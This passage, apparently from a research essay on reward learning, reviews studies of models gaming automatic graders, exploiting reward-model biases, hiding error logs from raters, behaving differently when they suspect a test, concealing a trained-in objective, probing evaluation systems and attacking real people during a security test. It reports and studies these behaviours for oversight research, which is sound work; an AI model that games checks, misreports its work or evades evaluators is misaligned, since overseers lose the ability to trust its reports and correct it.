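Filan also raised Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer who approves of an action by imagining where it leads can still be fooled by a bad result that looks good. An AI writing a book might get approval for its first paragraph because the overseer foresees a bestseller but not that it will be propaganda for AI. Lindner agreed that a model which exploited this would score well, but thought training was unlikely to produce one. For the method to fail, the overseer must foresee the attractive result but miss what is wrong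 with the route to it. He thought this more plausible if the approval came from a prediction market than from one person thinking it through.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. Some models wrote programs with a special case for every test input, which the researchers discouraged by penalising long programs. Adding a false citation to a summary also takes only one step. So MONA could stop a model from preparing to tamper with its raters or its record, but the model could still learn the raters' mistakes.

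The interview gives some reason to be less pessimistic about Demski's second difficulty. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that no human expert would have chosen, move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. Filan pointed out that experts didn't dismiss the move, and that looking about ten moves ahead often reveals why a strange opening move works. Lindner similarly finds it much easier to recognise a good research proposal than to write one. An approval-directed agent can therefore do better than its overseer, as long as the overseer can recognise good work. Lindner doesn't expect it to match the best that an agent trained on outcomes could do.

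### Pride in being honest

Byrnes thinks that people already do something like judging plans by another person's current view. For example, Alex might take pride in being honest and greatly admire Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh to think well of him, and could achieve this by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. If the trick worked, Hugh would be impressed. But when Alex considers the plan, he imagines what Hugh would think of the plan itself, and he imagines Hugh being appalled. That makes the plan unattractive before Alex has done anything.

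Byrnes attributes this to what he calls Approval Reward, a hypothesised innate drive that makes people feel good when they imagine someone they admire approving of them. The feeling is one consideration among many, so Alex might still deceive Hugh. But some people act on their self-image even when they are sure nobody will find out, or when they expect the people closest to them to despise them for it. If a human brain can work this way, the mechanism is compatible with general intelligence, but Byrnes says he doesn't know whether it leads to a safe AI.

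A commenter on the post asked what would correct Alex's idea of Hugh if it drifted away from what is actually good, since the real Hugh would never find out and couldn't object. The commenter also thought that people in philosophy and long-term strategy mostly wanted approval from real people, and couldn't think of any who worked mainly for the imagined approval of a historical or fictional character. Byrnes answered that he has no plan for building such an AI and is studying what brains can do. Wei Dai has a related worry that AI training needs either a great deal of data or fast, cheap feedback, and that philosophy and long-term strategy offer neither.

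The commenter's objection matters less where the missing information is factual. A company can give some raters an hour with the sources and compare their verdicts with the model's predictions. Suppose it does this for 1% of the 100,000 comparisons in the earlier example, where the rater's judgment and informed approval differ on 5,000 pairs. About 50 of those 5,000 would be checked this way. If 90% of labels follow the verdict of whoever gave them, the checked pairs supply about 127 bits of evidence for informed approval, and the 4,950 unchecked pairs supply about 12,600 bits against it. A learner that can't tell the groups apart will still learn the verdict raters reach in a hurry. But if each prompt states how long the rater had, the learner can fit both groups with one rule, in which the verdict depends on the time available.

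### Describing the evaluator to the model

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, developed a training method along these lines. Each training prompt describes the evaluator whose feedback the model is about to get, including that evaluator's flaws. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator. The method is meant to teach the model how feedback varies with the evaluator, so that it can extend the pattern to one it has never encountered. Harris and colleagues argue that it is easier to describe flawed feedback accurately than to give flawless feedback. Writing "this rater didn't open the sources" takes a few seconds, while opening them takes an hour. However, the company must know what its raters get wrong.

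They tried the method on political writing and on arithmetic. For the political test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote slanted answers to 3,240 pairs of prompts from opposing sides, using four editorial profiles that ranged from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The team fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on most of these answers. Some copies were trained with the correct profile in each prompt, some with no profile, and others with profiles shuffled at random. The models then answered 1,350 new pairs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers. For these new pairs, the copies trained with correct profiles were given a prompt describing an unbiased evaluator, which had never appeared in training.

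For the arithmetic test, a user gave an answer to a one-digit addition, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to reply that it was correct or incorrect. The simulated evaluator had a *suggestibility* $s$, which set the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer:

| The user's answer | Reward for replying "correct" | Reward for replying "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The larger of 1 and $s$ | 0 |
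| Wrong | $s$ | 1 |

During training, $s$ varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt gave it as a percentage of the maximum, from 33% to 100%. The final test used a label of 0%. Harris and colleagues trained nine copies of the model under each condition.

| Result | Before training | No label | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics: even-handed | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
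| Arithmetic: wrongly agreed with the user | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic: accuracy | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

On politics, correct labels closed a little under half the gap between the model trained without labels and the original. The trained model also refused far less often than the original, but a company that wanted even-handed answers would have done better not to train on slanted ones. The judge model and the model that wrote the training answers came from the same family, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as evidence of the effect's direction rather than its precise size.

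The gain in arithmetic is larger but less reliable. Three of the nine runs with correct labels kept the original model's tendency to agree. If those three still wrongly agreed about 48% of the time, the other six did so about 8% of the time. Models trained with correct labels agreed more when the label gave a higher suggestibility, as they should, while the label had little effect on models from the other two conditions.

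The reward table suggests why the labels mattered so much. The average value of $s$ in training was exactly 1, so when a user was wrong, a model without labels got the same expected reward for agreeing as for disagreeing and had no incentive to change. A model with labels could learn that disagreeing brought a higher reward whenever the label was below 67%, which was half the time. The label of 0% continues a pattern already in the training data. The team also chose which version of each model to keep partly by testing it at $s = 0.25$, which is inside the range held out from training. A company couldn't run that kind of test if it were training on subjects its raters can't check.

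### Looking up a standard or following a description

A model might use a label to recall what it has learned about the real evaluators who had that label. It would then have nothing to recall about an ideal evaluator who has never graded anything, and might discount a description of one. Or it might accept the description as information about how someone will judge its answer. Harris and colleagues say they are uncertain, but they expect at least some of this second response, because the label only has to settle something the model was unsure of.

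The experiments don't show that either kind of model consulted a better standard. The label in the political test described an evaluator who gives every perspective equal rigour, and a model could follow that description as an instruction. Shuffled labels are an imperfect control for this, since training on them teaches a model to ignore labels. The arithmetic label was just a number, so it contained no instruction. But a model already had what it needed to check a one-digit sum, so it could do well by learning that lower numbers mean less agreement.

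Summaries would be a harder test. A company could label training prompts with the time each rater had, from five minutes to thirty, and then ask for a summary for someone who has a week and will read every source. A model that had learned only how ratings changed with the rater's time might cite less and hedge more. One that worked out what the new reader would think would also avoid errors that no thirty-minute rater had caught, such as a correctly quoted figure that leaves out the patients who dropped out of the trial. To do that, it would have to use its own knowledge of the sources to predict a verdict it had never seen.

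A model that passed might still have either of two motives. If it pursues the ratings it will actually get, it has a reason to follow the description of the reader only while it believes that description. Once it learns that the real reader has ten minutes, the false citation would again raise its rating. If it instead pursues what the described reader would approve of, it has a reason to follow the description whether or not that reader exists. A test with a description that the model knows to be false would distinguish the two motives.

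## When the recorded label and the rater's judgment come apart

In the example of the misused sleep study, the rater clicked on a draft and the software stored the click correctly. A model that pursues the stored rating and a model that pursues the rater's opinion will write the same summaries unless something goes wrong between the rater and the rating that training uses, or a model gets access to that rating.

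| Situation | What raises the recorded label | What the rater would prefer | When it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model misjudges unusual text | Text with the quirk it overrates | Text that reads well | During training, once the model writes such text |
| An automatic grader is faulty | Whatever the grader accepts | Work that does the job | During training, and later wherever the grader is in use |
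| The software stores ratings wrongly | The draft the rater rejected | The draft the rater chose | During training |
| The model can alter its own record | Top marks, entered by the model | Honest work and an untouched record | Only after the model gains access |

An automatic grader replaces the rater, so in that row the rater's judgment means what a person would say after reading the work.

Errors by reward models, graders and databases affect a model during training, so training can reinforce behavior that gets more reward because of them. Training normally doesn't include a record that the model can edit, so the model's behavior when it first gets access to one depends on how far its learning from other situations generalizes.

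### Ratings stored wrongly

Random data-entry errors do little harm, just as random slips by raters do. Suppose raters prefer draft A to draft B 95% of the time, and the software reverses 5% of their answers at random. The database then shows A winning with probability

$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.905$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead over B shrinks from 2.9 points to 2.3. The order of the drafts doesn't change.

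Errors with a pattern, by contrast, can change which rule a model learns. Suppose a script swaps two columns and so reverses the labels in one batch of 1,000 comparisons, all of them about medicine. The idealized Bayesian learner from the earlier sections must now choose between the rule "what raters like" and the same rule with the clause "but the reverse on medical questions" added. If 90% of the labels follow the second rule, the batch supplies about 2,500 bits of evidence for it. That is enough to justify a description of 317 characters, and the extra clause needs only 36. The learner will therefore give bad medical answers on purpose, which is correct by the standard of the recorded label.

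This kind of mistake should be easy to find. Anyone who reads a few of the medical answers will notice that something is wrong, and a company that kept the original clicks can repair the database. The reward model's mistakes are harder to find because there is no original click to compare them with.

### Text that no rater has compared

A reward model will score any string of text, even one unlike anything in its training data. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used this property to study ten open reward models, scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as a name for the greatest thing ever. That meant about 128,000 answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma, including word fragments, pieces of computer code, emoji and several kinds of blank space. The same kind of search later revealed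 that the Gemma-based models lean toward words like "love".

Nine of the ten models were in the top twenty on a public leaderboard for reward models, yet the models ranked the tokens very differently, even those from the same developer. They also tended to overvalue common tokens. One of the Gemma-based models scored "LOVE" at 4.56 and "Love" at 4.28. If its scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, it predicts that raters would pick "LOVE" over "Love" 57% of the time. Raters probably don't care this much about capital letters.

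Two reward models that put a pair of answers in opposite orders could both be right, but only about different raters, so their disagreement doesn't prove that either is mistaken. The low scores that the models gave to words for groups such as Jews and Black people are a clearer case of a mistake. Christian and colleagues suggest that these scores may be a side effect of training meant to make models harmless. A rater who marks down an abusive answer is objecting to the abuse, but a reward model fitted to that rating may also mark down the name of the group that the answer abused.

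Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for biases in full responses, which are closer than single tokens to what people read. They had a language model propose biases in plain English and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favours responses with redundant spacing or invented content.

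Those two biases probably have different origins. Nobody asks for redundant spacing, so the bias toward it looks like an error in the reward model. Invented content may appeal to raters too, if they don't have time to check it. In that case the reward model has predicted its raters' judgment correctly, and the mistake arises because that judgment differs from an informed one.

The same doubt applies to flattery. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. It kept only the questions on which a model scored the correct answer highest when the user hadn't suggested an answer, then added a suggestion from the user. All five models still favoured agreement to a statistically significant degree, although the four newer ones did much better than the oldest. The paper classes this among the biases that simple adjustments to a model's internal activity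 fail to remove, because the bias and the useful part of the signal lie along the same direction.

So the models could give the right answer but moved away from it when a user disagreed. To find out whether this bias comes from the raters or the reward model, a company could show its raters the same pairs of answers. If the raters choose the accurate answer, collecting more of their comparisons and refitting the reward model should help. If they choose the agreeable one, more comparisons will only make the reward model more confident in that choice.

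### A model that knew its reward model's biases

A flaw in a reward model matters more if the main model learns to look for such flaws. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers built a model with this concealed aim, and four teams investigated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) so that others could study it.

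Synthetic documents and demonstrations taught the model to exploit the biases of reward models, and further training taught it not to admit this. The researchers left some biases out of the direct training to test whether the model would go beyond what it had practised. Sheshadri and colleagues report that its behaviour on unfamiliar tests shows a general aim of pleasing reward models.

Biases that a model never practised exploiting are a good test of whether it pursues the reward model's score, because a habit of exploiting one bias doesn't help with a different one. To exploit the new bias, the model has to apply what it knows about reward models. However, the researchers wrote the training material to give this model that aim. The result shows that a language model can pursue a reward model's score across biases it never practised exploiting, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary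 ratings produce such a model.

Asking the model about its aims gave less clear results. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviour it has learned. They developed these weights on several hundred other models whose trained-in behaviour they already knew. They then added the weights to the rebuilt model and asked it 100 general questions.

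| | Biases the model admitted exploiting, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Without the extra weights | 2 |
| With the extra weights | 16 |
| Of those 16, directly trained | 15 |
| Of those 16, picked up by generalization | 1 |

The model never said that it was trying to raise the reward model's score. It may have no such aim and have learned dozens of related habits instead. But Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the extra weights may be poor at bringing out a single cause behind many behaviours, because they were trained to report only one behaviour per model. So a model's own list of its bad habits doesn't settle whether a common aim lies behind them.

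### Cheating on automatic graders

Reward models score matters of opinion, but for programming and computer security, companies often use an automatic check, which can accept work that no person would. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how models behave under such checks. In its security tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within stated limits. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model took a shortcut that was outside the task's scope or against the rules. Another language model read each run and flagged attempts to cheat.

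Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs, without any prompt to do so. The newsletter post *the purchasable half* gives AISI's rates for four of the five models, each over 475 runs:

| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating | Approximate number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

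AISI treats such rates as lower bounds because the monitoring model may miss attempts to cheat. More capable models didn't cheat reliably more or less than weaker ones, and AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

One run went much further than the others. AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. It failed, and AISI doesn't say that the model meant to change its score; it may have been looking for the answer. But the case shows that a faulty test can lead a persistent model toward the systems that record its score, even if no one decided to give it access.

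A model could still learn to exploit a bad test without learning to edit its own reward. To see how far such lessons spread, researchers have trained models on programming problems with deliberate flaws. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an open replication of an Anthropic experiment, reports some wider misalignment after this kind of training. But wider misalignment can take many forms and need not include a tendency to edit the reward.

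AISI also examined the models' written reasoning, which might be expected to mention a score if they were pursuing one. Often the models didn't reason about the cheating step at all. In other runs, a model considered whether the step would be cheating and took it anyway. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, and even those that admitted the action often said it was allowed. AISI thinks some of them may really have misunderstood the rules.

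### Does gaming a grader show that a model pursues the score?

A model that exploits a faulty test might be pursuing the score for its own sake, following a habit that training reinforced, or acting on a mistaken belief about what its developers want. It might also be pursuing the score only as a means to a later goal, which *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, from Apollo Research, calls instrumental reward-seeking.

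All of these models would exploit a familiar kind of flaw, so watching one do it provides very little evidence about which it is. Suppose a score-pursuing model exploits familiar flaws 90% of the time and a model with the matching habit does so 80% of the time. Seeing the exploit multiplies the odds in favour of score-pursuit by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If the score-pursuing model also exploits a new kind of flaw 80% of the time, but the habit carries over in only 20% of cases, seeing that exploit multiplies the odds by 4. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why tests should use new kinds of flaws, as the auditing exercise did.

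*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a different approach, "honest tests", in which developers credibly promise a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it. A model that wants to keep its influence after deployment should refuse and hide its aims. The response of a model with only a set of habits will be hard to predict, because none of its habits fit such a strange offer.

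Testers can also keep the task the same but change what the model believes about how someone will judge its work. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports a simple version of this test, using a task that encourages a model to take a shortcut. In one of the two conditions compared, the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

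| Model | Took the shortcut without the sentence | Took the shortcut with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 behaved almost as though the sentence weren't there, as it would if its cheating were a habit. Fable 5.2 cut its cheating by about four-fifths. A model that wants a good result on whatever is being measured would do this, since it would learn from the sentence that its conduct is being measured. But so would a model that had thought shortcuts were acceptable and took the sentence as a hint that they weren't. A follow-up could help distinguish these explanations by telling the model that the benchmark measures behaviour and counts shortcuts as successes. A model pursuing the score should then go back to cheating, while one that had only needed a reminder should be much less willing to. The findings come from one task and a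 couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

Another of peralice's observations suggests that the model pursues the rater's judgment. In some runs, Fable 5.2 described its solution with numbers that differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference mattered. A false description doesn't affect an automatic test that only runs the code, so it helps only with a person or another model that reads it. In a single run, then, one target may shape the work and another may shape the model's description of it, which fits the view that training leaves a mixture of motives.

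Developers can sometimes remove the conflict between the recorded label and the rater's judgment by changing the instructions. If a grader rewards passing a faulty test, developers can instruct the model to pass that test. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that this makes a motive to follow instructions more likely to survive training, because following them no longer reduces reward. But the developers have to know about the flaw before they can write the instruction.

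### When the model suspects a test

Every experiment in this section took place in some kind of test, and recent models often notice that they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-deployment tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. That figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

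To see why this matters, write $s$ for the share of runs in which the model considers that it is in a test. Its overall rate of cheating is then

$$c = s\,c_s + (1-s)\,c_u$$

where $c_s$ is its rate in those runs and $c_u$ is its rate in the others. The rate that matters most for ordinary use may be closer to $c_u$. Suppose testers measure an overall rate of 5%. If the model considers the possibility of a test in half its runs, $c_u$ can't be more than 10%. If it does so in 96% of runs, $c_u$ could be anything from zero to 100%. A model that cheated in every unsuspecting run would add only four points to the total.

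Testers could look only at the runs in which the model suspected nothing, but 1,000 runs would give them just 40 of these. If the model cheated in none of the 40, its true cheating rate in such runs could still be about 7%. Those 40 runs might also be unrepresentative, perhaps because the tasks were too short to raise suspicion.

This calculation assumes the worst, because a model can think about being tested and still do what it would have done anyway. Anthropic has tried to measure how often the thought makes a difference. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the figures from the company's system card, the document it publishes about a model's testing. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the audit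 transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. As cheema points out, the system card gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Some evidence suggests that making a test more realistic doesn't always change how often a model cheats. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) made audits for reward hacking more realistic by giving the auditing system instructions, tools and code from real deployments. Their measure of realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of hacking didn't change significantly. That work dates from March 2026, before Fable 5.2, whose cheating depended heavily on one sentence about a benchmark.

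Selection by developers could make the problem worse. A company tests its models before releasing them and retrains or drops those that cheat. This works against a model that takes every reward on offer, as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues, but not against one that cheats only when it thinks nobody is testing it.

A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may also behave worse, doing things it would avoid if it thought real people could get hurt. Developers might then dismiss that behaviour as an artefact of the test. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation,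 but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, since a model pursuing the score would behave well there too.

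## When the rater's judgment and informed approval come apart

Training can reward bad work when the rater misjudges it, even if the software stores every click correctly, the graders work properly, and no model can access its own record. A rater's judgment can differ from informed approval for several reasons.

| Why the verdict differs | Example | What might correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The rater can't see part of what happened | An AI agent hides the error message from a failed installation | A complete log |
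| The rater lacks the time or skill to check | A summary cites a study of sleep as evidence about grades | An hour with the study |
| The answer flatters or persuades the rater | A chatbot praises a risky plan and its user gives a thumbs-up | A frank list of the risks |
| The rater misjudges what the model can do | A rater prefers a clip of fast driving that the car can't reliably repeat | The car's accident record |
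| Raters differ from one another | Two psychiatrists disagree about whether a chatbot must state that it isn't a professional | Possibly nothing |

Two psychiatrists who knew all the same facts might still disagree. A company training a model on both of their informed verdicts would then need a rule for combining them.

### What happened to the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents a thought experiment about a rater who can't see everything. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video they would rate highly. Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan that swaps the diamond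 for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera can produce a video in which the diamond looks perfectly safe.

The predictor has to keep track of tampering somehow to predict what a tampered camera will show. The designers therefore add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened.

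This training could produce either of two quite different reporters. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports that the diamond is in a robber's bag. The *human simulator* infers what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions, and reports that belief.

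| Case | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a thief in full view | Yes | Yes |
| Someone tapes a photograph over the lens, and people notice | No | No |
| The AI swaps in a fake that nobody could detect | No | Yes |

Training contains only cases like the thief and the photograph, so both reporters answer every question correctly. By the Bayesian calculation used earlier, the data provide zero bits of evidence for one over the other. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. An AI that chose its plans by the human simulator's answers would be pursuing the rater's judgment. A direct translator would instead give raters the facts they were missing. An approval-directed agent would need this if its overseer couldn't follow its plans.

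Christiano and colleagues then try to find training data that would separate the two. One person could operate the vault and try to fool another who is watching. If the operator supplies the labels, a reporter that simulates the watcher will get some wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate a more careful person, who checks for every trick that any human operator might think of. That reporter would fit all the operator's labels and still miss a trick that depended on physics unknown to people.

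The designers could also use AI assistants to teach people that physics. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that methods such as debate between AIs work as well as anyone could hope. Even then, training a network to predict what the camera shows might be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any explanation people can follow. The predictor would still contain knowledge that the best-taught human lacked, and a reporter that simulated that human would fit the labels. They conclude that better data isn't enough, and that training also needs something that favors the direct translator.

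Such pressure is hard to design. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since the truth includes details that people can't see. But a human simulator could also earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible.

This worst-case reasoning shows that a human simulator could fit the data, but Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Still, if a model correctly answers the questions people can check, we can't infer from this that its other answers are honest.

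### When hiding an error pays

The vault has a separate reporter, but a rater's blind spots also affect ordinary RLHF. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only part of what an AI did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. If $G(s)$ is the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and $o(s)$ is the part of it that the rater sees, then standard RLHF learns

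$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

where $B(s' \mid o(s))$ is the probability that the rater gives to the sequence $s'$ after seeing $o(s)$. The formula assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, with no random element.

In their example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install another package, CUDA. The rater reads only the log. The drivers are worth 1 point. Installing CUDA successfully adds 10, failing subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or hidden a failure, which is worth −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely gives such a log an expected value of −2, which is better than the −4 for an openly reported failure.

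| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects hiding even though the rater already suspects it half the time. With these values, open logging would look better only if the rater suspected hiding more than 5/6 of the time (about 83%).

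A very suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose that CUDA now installs successfully only 10% of the time, and that the rater is 90% sure a silent log conceals a failure. Stopping after the drivers is the best policy, with a true value of 1, but the rater values it at −4.4 because its log is silent. Trying CUDA openly has a true value of −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore selects an installation that will probably fail, because the rater scores it higher than stopping.

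Lang and colleagues call the first pattern *deceptive inflation*, looking better by increasing how much the rater overestimates the result. The second is *overjustification*, accepting a worse result to reduce how much the rater underestimates it. They prove that at least one of these patterns must occur whenever RLHF favours a policy that looks better to the rater than the best policy but is actually worse.

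The proof is short. Write $J$ for a policy's true average value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for how it looks to the rater, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates. Then for any policy

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

The policy that RLHF favours has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so the left side is larger for it. Its $E^+$ must therefore be larger or its $E^-$ smaller. A larger $E^+$ combined with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a smaller $E^-$ combined with a lower $J$ is overjustification. The proof does not assume that the model intends to deceive anyone, or even that it has a concept of the rater.

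The result assumes that the rater doesn't know how the model usually behaves. A perfectly rational rater who knew the exact policy would know how often it hid errors and would discount silent logs by the right amount, so the ratings would match the true values on average.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

If designers knew a rater's beliefs, they could take them into account. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy every time. A learner given the rater's beliefs chose the right policy in three of them, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck.

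It failed in the CUDA case with even odds because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant hid errors, so the ratings determine only an average of the two outcomes' values. A learner could conclude that success with hidden errors was very good and success with open logging was very bad, and still fit every rating. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect account of the rater's beliefs, a learner can't distinguish between two value functions if their difference averages out to the same constant under every belief that the rater's observations produce.

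Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the idea more realistic by describing a belief as a list of features that the rater thinks are present, since people don't assign probabilities to whole sequences of events. They mention an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that accounted for their belief that the hand had grasped the ball could attribute their approval to grasping rather than to the hand's position.

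One of their examples concerns computer code with a security vulnerability. With some invented scores, it works like this. A rater gives one piece of working code −4 because they notice a vulnerability. They give another piece +1 because it works and they don't notice that it has the same vulnerability. If a piece's score is the sum of the values of the features the rater sees in it, then

$$v_{\text{works}} = 1, \qquad v_{\text{works}} + v_{\text{vulnerable}} = -4$$

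so a vulnerability is worth −5 to this rater. A learner that knows the second piece is vulnerable can correct its score from 1 to −4 without asking the rater to look again. But if the rater had never noticed a vulnerability in any piece of code, the ratings would contain no information about how much vulnerabilities matter, and the learner could even infer that the rater likes them.

This defines informed approval fairly exactly, as the rater's own values applied to what is actually there. It also shows that the designers need one list of what the rater believed and another of what was true. Lang and Forré suggest building both lists from the internal representations of large general-purpose models, which they present as a theoretical proposal that nobody has tested yet. Getting the list of what was true from such a model is very similar to ARC's problem with the reporter. Evaluation-Conditioned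 Training, which describes an evaluator's flaws to the model in the prompt, requires less knowledge, but someone still has to know the flaws.

### Beliefs about what the model can do

A rater can see everything in a clip and still misjudge it because they are wrong about what would happen next. Suppose one clip shows a car taking a short road along the edge of a cliff, and another shows it taking a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that never slips. If a rater prefers it because they expect the trained car to drive perfectly, but the trained car is clumsy, training on their preference will teach the car to take a road where it could fall off the cliff.

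*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such expectations change what people prefer. Participants compared 15 pairs of simulated driving videos. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one saved time and the other drove more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the checks for attention and data quality, and the final analysis used 46 from each group.

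People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe overtaking ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, and the group that had watched nothing didn't differ significantly from either of the other groups. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. So the study is decent evidence that beliefs about a system can shift preferences, but it doesn't establish that ordinary raters start out with the wrong beliefs.

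A separate simulation measured how much a rater's wrong beliefs could lower a learner's score. The artificial learner had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff, and it made some fraction of its moves at random. When half its moves were random, labels from a rater who expected perfect execution led to an average score of −8.45, against −7.36 when the rater knew about the randomness. The pattern wasn't fully consistent, since with 10% random moves the rater who expected perfect execution produced the better result, 3.11 against 1.47.

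Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters what the current model does before asking for their preferences. Lang's model of the rater supports this, because raters who know how often an assistant hides errors can correctly interpret a log with no error messages. The sample of behaviour has to be representative, because a company could use videos that leave out the model's failures to get the ratings it wanted.

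### Wrong answers that people believed

Raters make mistakes even before training begins, and training might teach a model to cause more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this with real people, using tasks with known correct answers. On a factual question, a correct answer is a good substitute for informed approval, though it isn't the whole of it.

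In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write their own tests for it. The researchers compared small models of about 7 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. They mainly measured how often people accepted an answer as correct on questions that both versions had got wrong.

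| Task | Source of the reward in training | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A reward model fitted to people's ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | A reward model fitted to comparisons from a public chatbot site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a student wrote. Students made more mistakes on the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds on average against 540.

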